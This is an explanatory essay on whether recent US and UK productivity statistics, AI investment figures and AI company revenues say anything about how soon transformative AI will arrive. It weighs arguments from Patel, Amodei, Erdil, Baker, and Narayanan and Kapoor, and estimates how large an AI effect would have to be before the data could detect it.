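# What today's AI productivity evidence says about transformative AI

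## What do "productivity" and "transformative AI" mean here?

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. No system has had such an effect so far. Forecasters disagree about when one might, with estimates ranging from a few years to many decades, and part of their disagreement concerns economic statistics. Sceptics of early dates argue that a technology about to remake the economy would already be greatly increasing what workers produce, and that AI is not doing so. Others reply that AI now mostly helps people with some of their tasks, that doing whole jobs without people is a different matter, and that small gains could come before large ones.

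The two sides often argue about different things because "productivity" and "transformative AI" each have more than one meaning, and which evidence is relevant depends on the meaning used.

### Two measures of productivity

Productivity compares what an economy produces with what goes into producing it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two measures of it for the United States, described in *Office of Productivity and Technology*. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output divided by a combined measure of all the inputs statisticians can count, chiefly labour and capital. Capital here includes machines, buildings, software and research.

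The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the contrast with firms that dig trenches:

- **Labour productivity.** Ten workers digging by hand finish a mile of trench a day, or a tenth of a mile each. Two workers with an excavator also finish a mile, or half a mile each, so their labour productivity is five times as high.
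- **TFP.** The excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so both firms use the equivalent of ten workers per mile and their TFP is equal. A third firm, with two workers and the same excavator, digs a mile and a half, so its TFP is 50% higher.

For a whole economy, statisticians work with growth rates, using a method that the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957. They take the growth of output and subtract the growth of capital and the growth of labour, each multiplied by its share of total cost. What remains is TFP growth. Rearranging the terms gives the link between the two measures:

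Labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in workers' skills and experience)

Suppose, for example, that output grows by 3% in a year, hours by 1% and capital by 4%. Capital's share is 40%, and the mix of skills stays the same. Labour productivity has grown by 2%. The extra capital and hours account for 2.2 points of the growth in output (0.4 × 4 plus 0.6 × 1), which leaves TFP growth of 0.8%. The other 1.2 points of labour productivity growth came from giving each worker more equipment.

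A firm that spends heavily on AI and gets just enough extra output to cover the cost raises its labour productivity but not its TFP. TFP therefore comes closer to measuring whether AI yields more than it costs. But TFP is a residual that also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, so it doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

The media usually quote labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That sector produced about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2023, and its productivity has grown about 2.1% a year over the long run.

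### Why investment in AI shows up first

AI can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using it. GDP is the value of what a country produces, which statisticians calculate by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. A new data centre counts as investment, so it enters GDP during construction, whether or not its computers turn out to be useful.

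GDP measures domestic production, so imports are subtracted from spending. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million, net exports fall by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI-related investment added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Net imports of computers and parts had subtracted 0.45 points. In the last quarter of 2025, such investment contributed about 0.75 points before subtracting imports and only 0.14 points after. A data-centre boom can therefore add a lot or very little to GDP growth, depending on how many servers were imported that quarter.

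Both figures record what companies chose to spend, which reveals something about their expectations but is not evidence that AI works. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) similarly distinguishes AI's effect on GDP through the investment boom, which is already happening, from its effect on productivity, which economists still debate.

Once a data centre is running, it becomes part of the capital stock, and statisticians spread its services over its working life. More capital per hour can then raise labour productivity. TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra inputs account for. That may take a long time, because the equipment keeps changing. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) likens the buildout to an "investment-specific technology shock", in which each generation of equipment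 is cheaper and more powerful than the last but firms must keep buying to benefit. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), the source of the GDP estimates, describes a sequence that economists often associate with general-purpose technologies, in which capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms adopt the technology and invest, and only then do productivity gains show in aggregate figures.

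### What would count as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016) wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to give context for a plan by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to make AI risks a major priority that year. His short definition of the term is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

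The bar for "transformative AI" is very high, and readers tend to underestimate it. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people took the phrase to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. An office technology that added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth would be a major economic event but would fall well short of that.

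Karnofsky also gave a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could replace human scientists entirely, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could work unaided, at roughly the cost of employing people, on the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for example as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

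The condition about jobs concerns what a system is able to do, so a system could meet it while most employers went on hiring people. The short definition instead requires the transition to take place, so nobody could be sure that a system qualified until some of the consequences had arrived. Some later writers also require the transition to be fast. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford, attributes to Karnofsky a transition "over a much shorter time period", but his 2016 wording does not include that condition.

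OpenAI defines the related idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Such definitions compare machines with people. Karnofsky wanted a term that didn't depend on this comparison, because AI that excelled at a few branches of science and was poor at everything else might still change the world.

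Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, put a number on the Industrial Revolution comparison in an interview with Filan (2021), published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She described transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy was then doubling about every 25 years, or growing a little under 3% a year. Under her definition it would double every two and a half years, or grow roughly 30% a year. The factor of ten comes from the rise in world output growth from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850.

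In her written definition, the tenfold acceleration also assumes that the software is "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, which argues that GDP is a poor guide for AI forecasts. So the definition describes what a system could do to growth if it were used that widely, and is not a forecast of growth in the year the system appears.

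Suppose a company finishes such a system in January and only a few thousand firms have started using it by December. World growth for the year might be 3%, but the system would still be transformative in Cotra's sense. Her forecasting model also estimates when the system could be made, and the growth would come afterwards. As a stand-in for the arrival date, she used the date when somebody could afford the computation to train a model that would transform the world if many copies of it "were deployed everywhere". She acknowledged that a shortage of data or suitable training environments could push the real date later.

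Under Cotra's condition, slow adoption doesn't stop a system from meeting the definition. But nobody can observe full use before it happens, so anyone who says a system meets the definition has to infer it from tests, trials with workers and early adopters' results. Even profitable adoption can take years. An insurer might profit from handing its claims desk to software and still need two years to connect its records, satisfy its regulator and rewrite its contracts. Cotra's condition leaves out that delay, whereas the statistics include it.

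Economic data are still relevant under her definition. If a system were profitable to use almost everywhere, many firms would have a strong reason to use it. If growth nevertheless stayed ordinary for long enough, that would suggest that the system was weaker than its proponents believed, or that something was stopping firms from adopting it.

### Capability, deployment and measured output

Distinguishing three quantities avoids much confusion. Capability is what AI systems can do, and at what cost. Deployment is how widely people and firms use them, and for which work. Measured output is what statistical agencies record. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) uses a finer breakdown, with separate categories for benchmark results, AI's effect on its users' productivity, adoption, the kinds of task people give it, and effects on hiring and wages. Each is measured differently,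 and gains in one need not lead to gains in the next.

An AI system might be capable of drafting a standard contract in a minute, where a lawyer needs two hours, and still never be deployed. The firm's insurer may forbid the tool. The system may get one clause in fifty wrong, so that a lawyer has to reread everything. It may also cost too much to run, as the most capable systems sometimes do when they are new.

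Suppose the lawyer does use it. She saves two hours and spends them on unnecessary emails. She drafts the same number of contracts, and her measured hours are unchanged because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts all paid time at work, including coffee breaks. Deployment has increased, but labour productivity has not. It would rise if she drafted more contracts, or if the firm got the same number from fewer paid hours.

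GDP can miss a real gain because it mostly records what people pay for. If a client who used to pay $500 for a contract gets an equally good one from a free chatbot, recorded spending on legal services falls by $500, although the client is better off. Some of that money will be counted when the client spends it on something else, but the value of the free contract is never counted.

Quality causes a similar problem. When a product improves and its price stays the same, statisticians try to record the improvement as a fall in price, which raises measured output. They can do this fairly well for a computer with more memory, but it is much harder for a better diagnosis or sounder legal advice. Improvements they miss do not raise measured output.

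Statisticians estimate the output of government, private households and many nonprofits mainly from what their workers earn. If a tax office handled twice as many cases with the same staff and payroll, its recorded output would hardly change. Because this method tends to show little or no productivity growth even when workers get more done, the bureau leaves these activities out of its main productivity figures, though they still count toward GDP.

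Measured growth also depends on how statisticians combine different goods. They weight each one by its share of spending. If AI cut the price of translation by 90% and people bought twice as much of it, spending on translation would fall to a fifth of its old level, so further improvements in translation would add much less to total growth. Goods that AI had not made cheaper would make up a growing share of total spending.

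Free services and unrecorded quality improvements could plausibly hide a modest early gain, which would be difficult to detect anyway. It is hard to imagine them hiding a world economy that doubled every two and a half years, because growth that fast would include enormous quantities of housing, energy and medicine that people pay for. The weighting effect is a bigger problem, because if some large part of the economy were hard to automate, measured growth could stay well below Cotra's tenfold mark even while daily life changed as much as it did in the nineteenth century. Such a world would meet Karnofsky's short definition but not Cotra's.

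The statistics can also overstate the gains from AI. Data-centre construction raises GDP without any gain from using AI, as the Federal Reserve figures show. Output per hour can rise because a recession has put the least productive firms out of business, or because experienced workers make up a larger share of the workforce.

A flat productivity figure soon after a new system appears could reflect weak technology, slow adoption or poor measurement, and the figure alone can't show which. If it is still flat many years later, slow adoption becomes a less convincing explanation. The question is what measured output reveals about the capability of AI systems, both now and in a few years.

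## How do sceptics argue from small gains to a distant transformation?

The sceptical argument starts with statistics about the present and ends with a forecast, so it needs something to connect the two. Written out in full, it has three premises (1, 2 and 4) and two conclusions (3 and 5):

1. AI has added little to measured productivity so far, and the companies that sell it earn little compared with what employers pay in wages.
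2. If AI systems could do most paid work, or were close to being able to, both figures would be much larger.
3. So today's systems cannot do most paid work and are not close to it.
4. Whatever keeps the gains small will take a long time to overcome.
5. So transformative AI is a long way off.

Few people dispute that today's systems fall short. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects extremely capable AI within a few years. Even he agreed that nobody has it yet, in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. People disagree about how far off such AI is, and sceptics give different reasons for thinking it distant. Some say the systems lack abilities that will take years to develop. Others project the growth of AI's economic effects and find it too slow. Others expect law, institutions and physical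 processes to hold back even very good AI. These reasons are harder to combine than they might seem, because anyone who blames institutions for the small gains has to admit that capable AI could exist without showing up in the figures, which contradicts premise 2.

### Today's systems are too weak

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that firms use AI so little outside programming because the models lack abilities that most work requires, above all the ability to learn on the job, which researchers call continual learning. He calls it "cope" to explain the low use by saying that new technologies take time to spread.

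Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist talked about deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train. Patel thought this missed why people are worth employing, which is that nobody has to build a training programme for them to learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Most jobs involve many such tasks a day, and they change from one day to the next.

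As evidence, he compares AI labs' revenue with wages. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks employers would spend trillions on AI that could match them. The labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude smaller, he wrote, because the models are nowhere near as capable. That overstates the gap. A ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone was earning $9 billion to $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to Amodei. The gap was closer to a factor of about 1,000, and revenue has grown quickly since.

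Revenue is also an imperfect guide to value. The economist Dean Baker makes this point about share prices in *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* (2026). He writes that internet providers such as Verizon and Comcast collect only a tiny fraction of what society has gained from the internet. Competition could likewise leave AI companies with a small share of the gains, especially since Chinese firms charge a fifth or a tenth of the American price for models that are almost as good. Users could therefore gain a lot even if AI companies' revenue stayed low. But if AI replaced most office workers, the change would still be visible in employers' lower wage bills.

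### Would an AI worker be easier to take on than a person?

Patel argues against slow diffusion by comparing AI with new hires. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says AGI could do whatever lets skilled immigrants join an economy immediately. Patel thinks AI would be easier to bring in than a person, because it could read a company's entire message history and files in minutes and pick up whatever other copies had learned. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm that had vetted one copy of a system could start another. Since companies hire people despite these difficulties, he argues, they should adopt such AI quickly.

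Byrnes is probably right about the costs of recruitment and training, but other costs are higher for AI at first. A firm that hires a human accountant already has a contract, a payroll, insurance and rules about who may see which records, all designed for people. The first AI accountant needs new versions of most of these, which later copies can reuse, so the delay comes mostly at the start. Immigrants are also a less favourable example than Byrnes suggests, since a foreign doctor often has to requalify before treating anyone.

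The supply of chips sets another limit. Ege Erdil, then at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts a human brain at about 10¹⁵, which makes the chips equivalent to about four million brains. Nobody knows whether software would need more or less computation than a brain, and the stock of chips has grown since. But on those figures, even a perfect substitute for an office worker could have filled only a small fraction of the world's office jobs in its first year.

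Patel's comparison also applies only to a complete substitute. If a system can do nine-tenths of an accountant's job, the firm still needs an accountant and has to reorganise the work around both. So slow uptake is good evidence that no complete substitute exists, but it doesn't show how much is missing. Patel's dates don't come from this comparison. He guesses that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. He expects AGI, which he defines as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two, and he expects its effects to be explosive when it comes.

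Patel's own record also makes him cautious. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Developers have since solved several problems that he thought stood in the way, but the automation hasn't happened. This suggests that more pieces may be missing even after continual learning is solved, and that nobody, including Patel, is good at identifying them in advance.

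### Amodei's reply

When Patel put the argument to him, Amodei answered that diffusion can be "fast, but not infinitely fast". He described two steep curves, one for what models can do and one, lagging somewhat, for their spread through the economy. His main evidence was Anthropic's annual revenue, which he said rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025.

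His example of delay was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is easy to install, yet individual developers and start-ups adopt it many months before large companies do. In a large company, lawyers have to review the tool, it has to pass security checks, and executives have to approve perhaps $50 million of spending and explain to their managers how 3,000 developers will start using it. This is the best evidence in his reply because both kinds of customer get the same product, so a lack of ability in the tool can't explain why large companies adopt it so much later. But he describes a delay of months, and Patel said he could accept "a slight slowdown".

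The two men disagree more about continual learning. Amodei thinks broad training and a model's ability to absorb a very long text before answering may be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would certainly be enough to earn trillions of dollars. He pointed out that programmers rarely complain that Claude is unfamiliar with their code, because it reads the code first. Patel replied that programming is unusual because most of what a new colleague needs to know about a project is written in the code, and few other jobs have such a record.

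Amodei gave the geniuses about an even chance of arriving within one to three years and a 90% chance within ten. Trillions in revenue might follow a year or two later, or at a stretch five. His spending reflects that uncertainty. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if he bought enough computing for that and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt, so he is buying enough for hundreds of billions in revenue. Amodei sells the product whose spread he is forecasting, which is a reason to discount his optimism, but here his own money depends on the delay being real.

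### The gains are growing too slowly

Patel also writes that models are getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. Erdil uses a similar observation to forecast dates.

Erdil first estimates the wages paid worldwide for jobs that people can do from home. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and these jobs account for 46% of US wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling this up to the world and allowing for the smaller share of such jobs in most other countries gives about $20 trillion. Erdil then asks when AI revenue would reach that level, using Nvidia's sales as his measure. If they kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach it in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to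 $800 billion in 2000 and then grew far more slowly.

The answer depends heavily on how much growth slows. Take a simplified case in which revenue has to double seven times and the next doubling takes a year:

- At a constant growth rate, the seven doublings take seven years.
- If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, which is about the slowdown Erdil thinks most plausible, the second doubling takes 1.4 years, the seventh takes 8.5, and the total is 26 years.
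- If the growth rate halves with each doubling, which is what happens when sales rise by a fixed number of dollars each quarter, the total is 127 years.

All three projections start from the same revenue, so the time to transformation depends mostly on the assumed slowdown and very little on the size of today's gains. In April 2025, Erdil's own median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of this happening within ten. He doesn't expect economic growth to speed up much until AI has automated a large part of the economy, so his timeline for fast growth is at least as long.

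His colleague Tamay Besiroglu expects remote work to be automated somewhat earlier. In a 2025 interview that he and Erdil gave to Patel, Besiroglu said that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not be a big surprise, but that $500 billion would change his view a lot. Erdil added that people spend trillions on oil, too.

Baker works from national productivity figures instead. He estimates that share prices in 2026 make sense only if productivity grows by 4% to 5% a year. Over the latest three quarters he found average growth of 1.1%, using his own guess for the most recent one. During the internet boom, productivity growth passed 3.5%, and the pickup had lasted more than four and a half years by the time shares peaked in March 2000. Three quarters are too few to establish a trend, and even growth of 4% to 5% would fall far short of Cotra's tenfold acceleration. Baker has a good case that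 no AI productivity boom had arrived by mid-2026, but his figures are weak evidence about the 2030s.

Another way to forecast AI's effect on productivity is to combine the share of tasks it affects with the average cost saving on those tasks, as Acemoglu (2025) does in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. According to Baker, this gives a productivity gain of 0.7% after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. That is the lowest estimate in Baker's list, where the highest is 0.3 to 0.6 points a year. It is so low largely because Acemoglu expects AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within the decade, as MIT Sloan reports.

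According to the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, that share comes from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so it reflects what AI could do at about that time. The critique's main complaint is that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. His estimate may still be reasonable for AI with roughly those abilities, but it can't show that AI will stay that limited, because that is one of its assumptions.

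### The obstacles will remain

In 2023, Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, argued that obstacles will hold back transformative AI in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient. They define transformative AI by its measured economic effect, so a law that keeps AI out of hospitals would delay the transformation by their definition but not by Cotra's, which assumes AI is fully used.

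The sceptics' central idea is that whatever AI can't improve limits the growth of everything else. If AI made writing a hundred times faster and did nothing for construction, they suggest, the economy might only double in size. They argue that AI may be slow to improve some things because robots lag far behind language models, much expert knowledge has never been written down, and some obstacles are political. London, for example, still pays Underground drivers close to twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them wholly or partly has existed for decades.

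They also cite the economist Eli Dourado, who doubts that AI will bring a growth revolution because housing, energy, transport and health care are heavily regulated and involve complicated physical work. Together these sectors make up more than a third of US GDP.

The technical part of the essay has dated faster than the rest. Ramani and Wang took OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a possible sign that greater scale was no longer worthwhile, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Dourado's point has held up better, since regulation does not ease just because models improve. The point is weaker for AI that could do most jobs, which would be worth vastly more than the wages a city saves with driverless trains. Governments would then face much stronger pressure to change the rules, and few historical cases show how long regulation survives that much pressure.

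The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place even more weight on institutions. In a 2025 post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They split the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: developing a capability, building a product, early adoption by users, and the changes to organisations and laws that follow. Releasing a product to millions of people completes only the second stage. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

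Low use could explain small gains even if AI isn't weak. Narayanan, in a presentation for the World Bank, noted that 40% of US adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Those figures imply a substantial gain of about 25% in the hours when people use it. Patel would answer that people use it for so few hours because it can't do the rest of their work. Usage figures alone can't show which explanation is right, because use would be low either way.

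Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label of sceptic and compare AI to electricity. They say a disappointing model release should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, because it doesn't depend on models being weak. By the same reasoning, small gains today don't show that capable AI is distant. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

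### What would have to be true

Patel used his own video editors as a test case in the Amodei interview. Over several months, an editor learns what Patel and his audience like, and Patel asked when AI would be able to do the same. The positions differ most clearly on what would happen once AI could do this.

If Patel is right, businesses would take on AI workers that could learn a job as a person does about as fast as chips allowed, and today's low revenue would be a sign that current systems lack that ability. This would require procurement, liability and regulation to slow firms down very little. For Amodei to be right, existing methods would have to produce such a system within a few years, and trillions in revenue would have to follow within about five years of that. For Narayanan and Kapoor to be right, institutions would have to go on resisting even a system with that ability. Erdil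 could be wrong about all of them and still be right about his dates, provided revenue growth slows as he expects and AI research doesn't accelerate much before the rest of the economy.

Until someone builds a system that can learn an editor's job, all of these positions are compatible with small gains in the national statistics.

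## What do national productivity statistics show so far?

American productivity is growing at a healthy rate, faster than in the 2010s, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. The sceptical argument starts from the claim that AI has added little to measured productivity.

### The American figures

Output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data reported by the news agency ANI (2026). Economists had expected 2.8%, according to Mutikani's Reuters article *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. An annualised rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output per hour rose by about 0.9% from the second quarter. It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Annualised growth was weaker in the two quarters before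 the spring, averaging about 1.4%.

BLS will probably revise the 3.6% up. When it published that figure on 5 November, the Commerce Department estimated that GDP had grown 3.4% in the quarter. On 25 November the department raised its estimate to 4.3%, because consumers had spent more and businesses had invested more, mostly in AI, than first estimated (Khaleej Times, *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October*, 2026). If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses and hours stayed as first reported, productivity growth would be nearly 5% annualised and about 2.4% over the year.

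Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the current business cycle began at the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the release for the end of 2025, so growth has so far returned to normal after a weak decade.

Annual productivity growth was 2.1% in 2021, −1.5% in 2022, 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024. For 2025, BLS first published 2.2% and then revised it to 2.1%, as reprinted in the trade paper Used Car News under the title *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Average growth depends heavily on the starting year. The annual figures for 2023 to 2025 average 2.4%, but adding 2022 lowers the average to 1.4%. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth from then until late 2025 at 2.7%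 a year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks before that starting point, which makes AI look like a natural explanation, but productivity had also just fallen, because businesses increased hours by 4.0% in 2022 and output by only 2.5%.

### Did AI cause the pickup?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible in US productivity data, according to The Decoder's summary, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. BLS had just cut its count of American jobs by about 403,000, while GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 was, he wrote, a strong 3.7%. High output from fewer workers, he argued, "is the hallmark of productivity growth". He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and concluded that firms were moving from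 investing in AI to a "harvest phase". He acknowledged that the data are noisy and that a trend takes several quarters to confirm. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

He was right about the jobs. BLS lowered its estimate of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 without changing its output estimates, which raised productivity growth for 2024 by 0.2 percentage points. His other numbers have held up less well. The first official estimate of GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025 was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, and annual productivity growth was 2.1%. If a harvest had begun in 2025, growth should also have picked up in 2026. But productivity rose 2.5% over the year to the last quarter of 2025 and 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The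 latter figure may become 2.4% once BLS incorporates the new GDP estimate.

The Economist, in an analysis republished by Mint, examined the same puzzle of strong output and weak hiring and found little evidence of an AI boom. Employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month in 2025, while the economy grew by 2.2%. The gap between output growth and job growth was about two points, and it has been at least that large in nearly a third of the years since 1950. The analysis also offers several explanations for the gap that don't involve workers using AI.

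Tighter immigration rules have removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. This raises average productivity without making anybody more productive. In an economy of 100 people where 90 produce $100 an hour each and ten produce $40, the average is $94. If one of the ten leaves, the average rises 0.6%, to about $94.55, although the economy produces less than before. A sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect. Tariffs may have contributed too, by making companies hesitant to hire.

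Another explanation is the investment boom. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related spending supplied about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, before subtracting imported equipment. The boom has continued, with investment in information-processing equipment growing at an annualised 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

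Furman's figure is a poor guide to productivity, even apart from imports. Building a data centre adds hours of work as well as output, so it directly raises average output per hour only if those hours produce more than the average hour. Chip designers' hours probably do, but it is less clear that electricians' do. The boom also raises labour productivity by giving each worker more equipment, a gain that TFP leaves out. The Economist reports that research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco finds underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of such investment. This is the strongest evidence against Brynjolfsson. His theory, the productivity J-curve, allows for poor figures while firms are still reorganising, but if that explains the near-zero gains, the harvest he described had not begun.

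In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. However, they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They published the paper in November but completed most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

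The Economist also estimated AI's contribution from the bottom up. Surveys suggest that the share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Studies in real workplaces find average productivity gains of 15% to 30% when people use it. Multiplying the 1.6-point increase in hours by these gains adds about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The Economist calls this estimate almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. It would still be between a tenth and a quarter of all productivity growth in 2025, even though only about 41% of American workers used the technology at work that November.

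### Do the industries that use AI most do better?

If AI is raising productivity, productivity should be growing fastest in the industries that use it most. National averages hide differences between industries. If productivity growth rose by five percentage points in an industry that produces 6% of the economy's output, national productivity growth would rise by only 0.3 points.

In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, the *Financial Times* columnist Soumaya Keynes describes a study by economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They asked workers how much time AI tools saved them and averaged the answers by industry. They then compared each industry's productivity growth between ChatGPT's release and the second quarter of 2025 with its growth from 2015 to 2019. The industries whose workers reported the biggest time savings, including information services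 and professional, scientific and technical services, also had unusually fast productivity growth. The correlation strengthened slightly with another quarter of data.

Comparing each industry with its own past addresses the objection that innovative industries adopt new tools early and were growing fast anyway. But it can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same industries at about the same time. For example, technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and then cut staff, and a company that sheds surplus workers while keeping its sales records a large productivity gain with or without AI. Workers may also overestimate the time they save with AI, or spend it unproductively.

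Productivity growth in the information sector is also hard to interpret. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity there has been growing much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. The sector includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. When a model developer with a few thousand employees sells billions of dollars' worth of AI, output per hour in the sector rises. Those sales are real production, but they are weak evidence of what the customers gained.

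Keynes mentions a broader study, co-authored by Jonathan Haskel, of American investment in all kinds of software. It estimates that software may account for as much as half of the increase in productivity growth between 2012–2017 and 2017–2024. This makes it more plausible that digital technology contributed to the pickup, but the study can't isolate the effect of generative AI, which very few businesses used for most of that period.

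### Britain

British productivity has also been growing quickly. Output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as output rose 2.0% and hours worked fell 0.5%, according to Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures reported in News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026). British productivity grew slightly faster than American productivity over the year, with a far smaller data-centre boom.

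Keynes reports that Tera Allas, a senior adviser at McKinsey, looked for the American industry pattern in British data and found no evidence that industries adopting AI had unusually high productivity growth. Keynes suggests that a higher minimum wage may have eliminated some low-paid jobs, which would raise average productivity just as the departure of farm workers did in America. Productivity can therefore grow strongly in a year when the industry figures show no sign of AI.

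British productivity growth has also been weaker since 2019 than in the latest year. Output per hour was 8.8% above its 2019 average, which is about 1.2% a year. That is no faster than the 1.3% average the ONS reports for 1997 to 2024.

With this release, the ONS changed how it counts labour. Productivity growth between 1997 and 2024 averaged 1.1% a year on the old method, and the new method changes that average by 0.2 points. The output figures did not change, so the difference comes entirely from how statisticians count workers and their hours.

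### How large would an effect have to be?

An AI effect has to stand out from the ordinary variation in the statistics, and the BLS release shows how large that variation is. From 2023 to 2025, annualised quarterly productivity growth in the American business sector ranged from −1.0% to 5.2%. It averaged 2.9%, and a typical quarter was about 1.9 percentage points from that average (the standard deviation).

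Averaging more quarters reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of their number. Researchers usually ask for an effect at least twice as large as the remaining noise before they call it distinguishable from zero. If AI adds *d* percentage points to annual growth, it passes that test once

2 × 1.9 / √(number of quarters) = *d*

which simplifies to a waiting time of (1.9 / *d*)² years.

| Growth added by AI (points a year) | Years before it stands out |
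|---|---|
| 0.07 (Acemoglu's forecast, as Baker gives it) | over 700 |
| 0.25 (low end of The Economist's estimate) | 58 |
| 0.5 (high end) | 14 |
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | a single quarter |

These waiting times are optimistic. They assume that the rate of productivity growth without AI is known, and even then an effect of the stated size would pass the test only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% roughly doubles the wait. The calculation also treats quarters as independent, which is reasonable for these twelve quarters because growth in neighbouring ones is almost uncorrelated.

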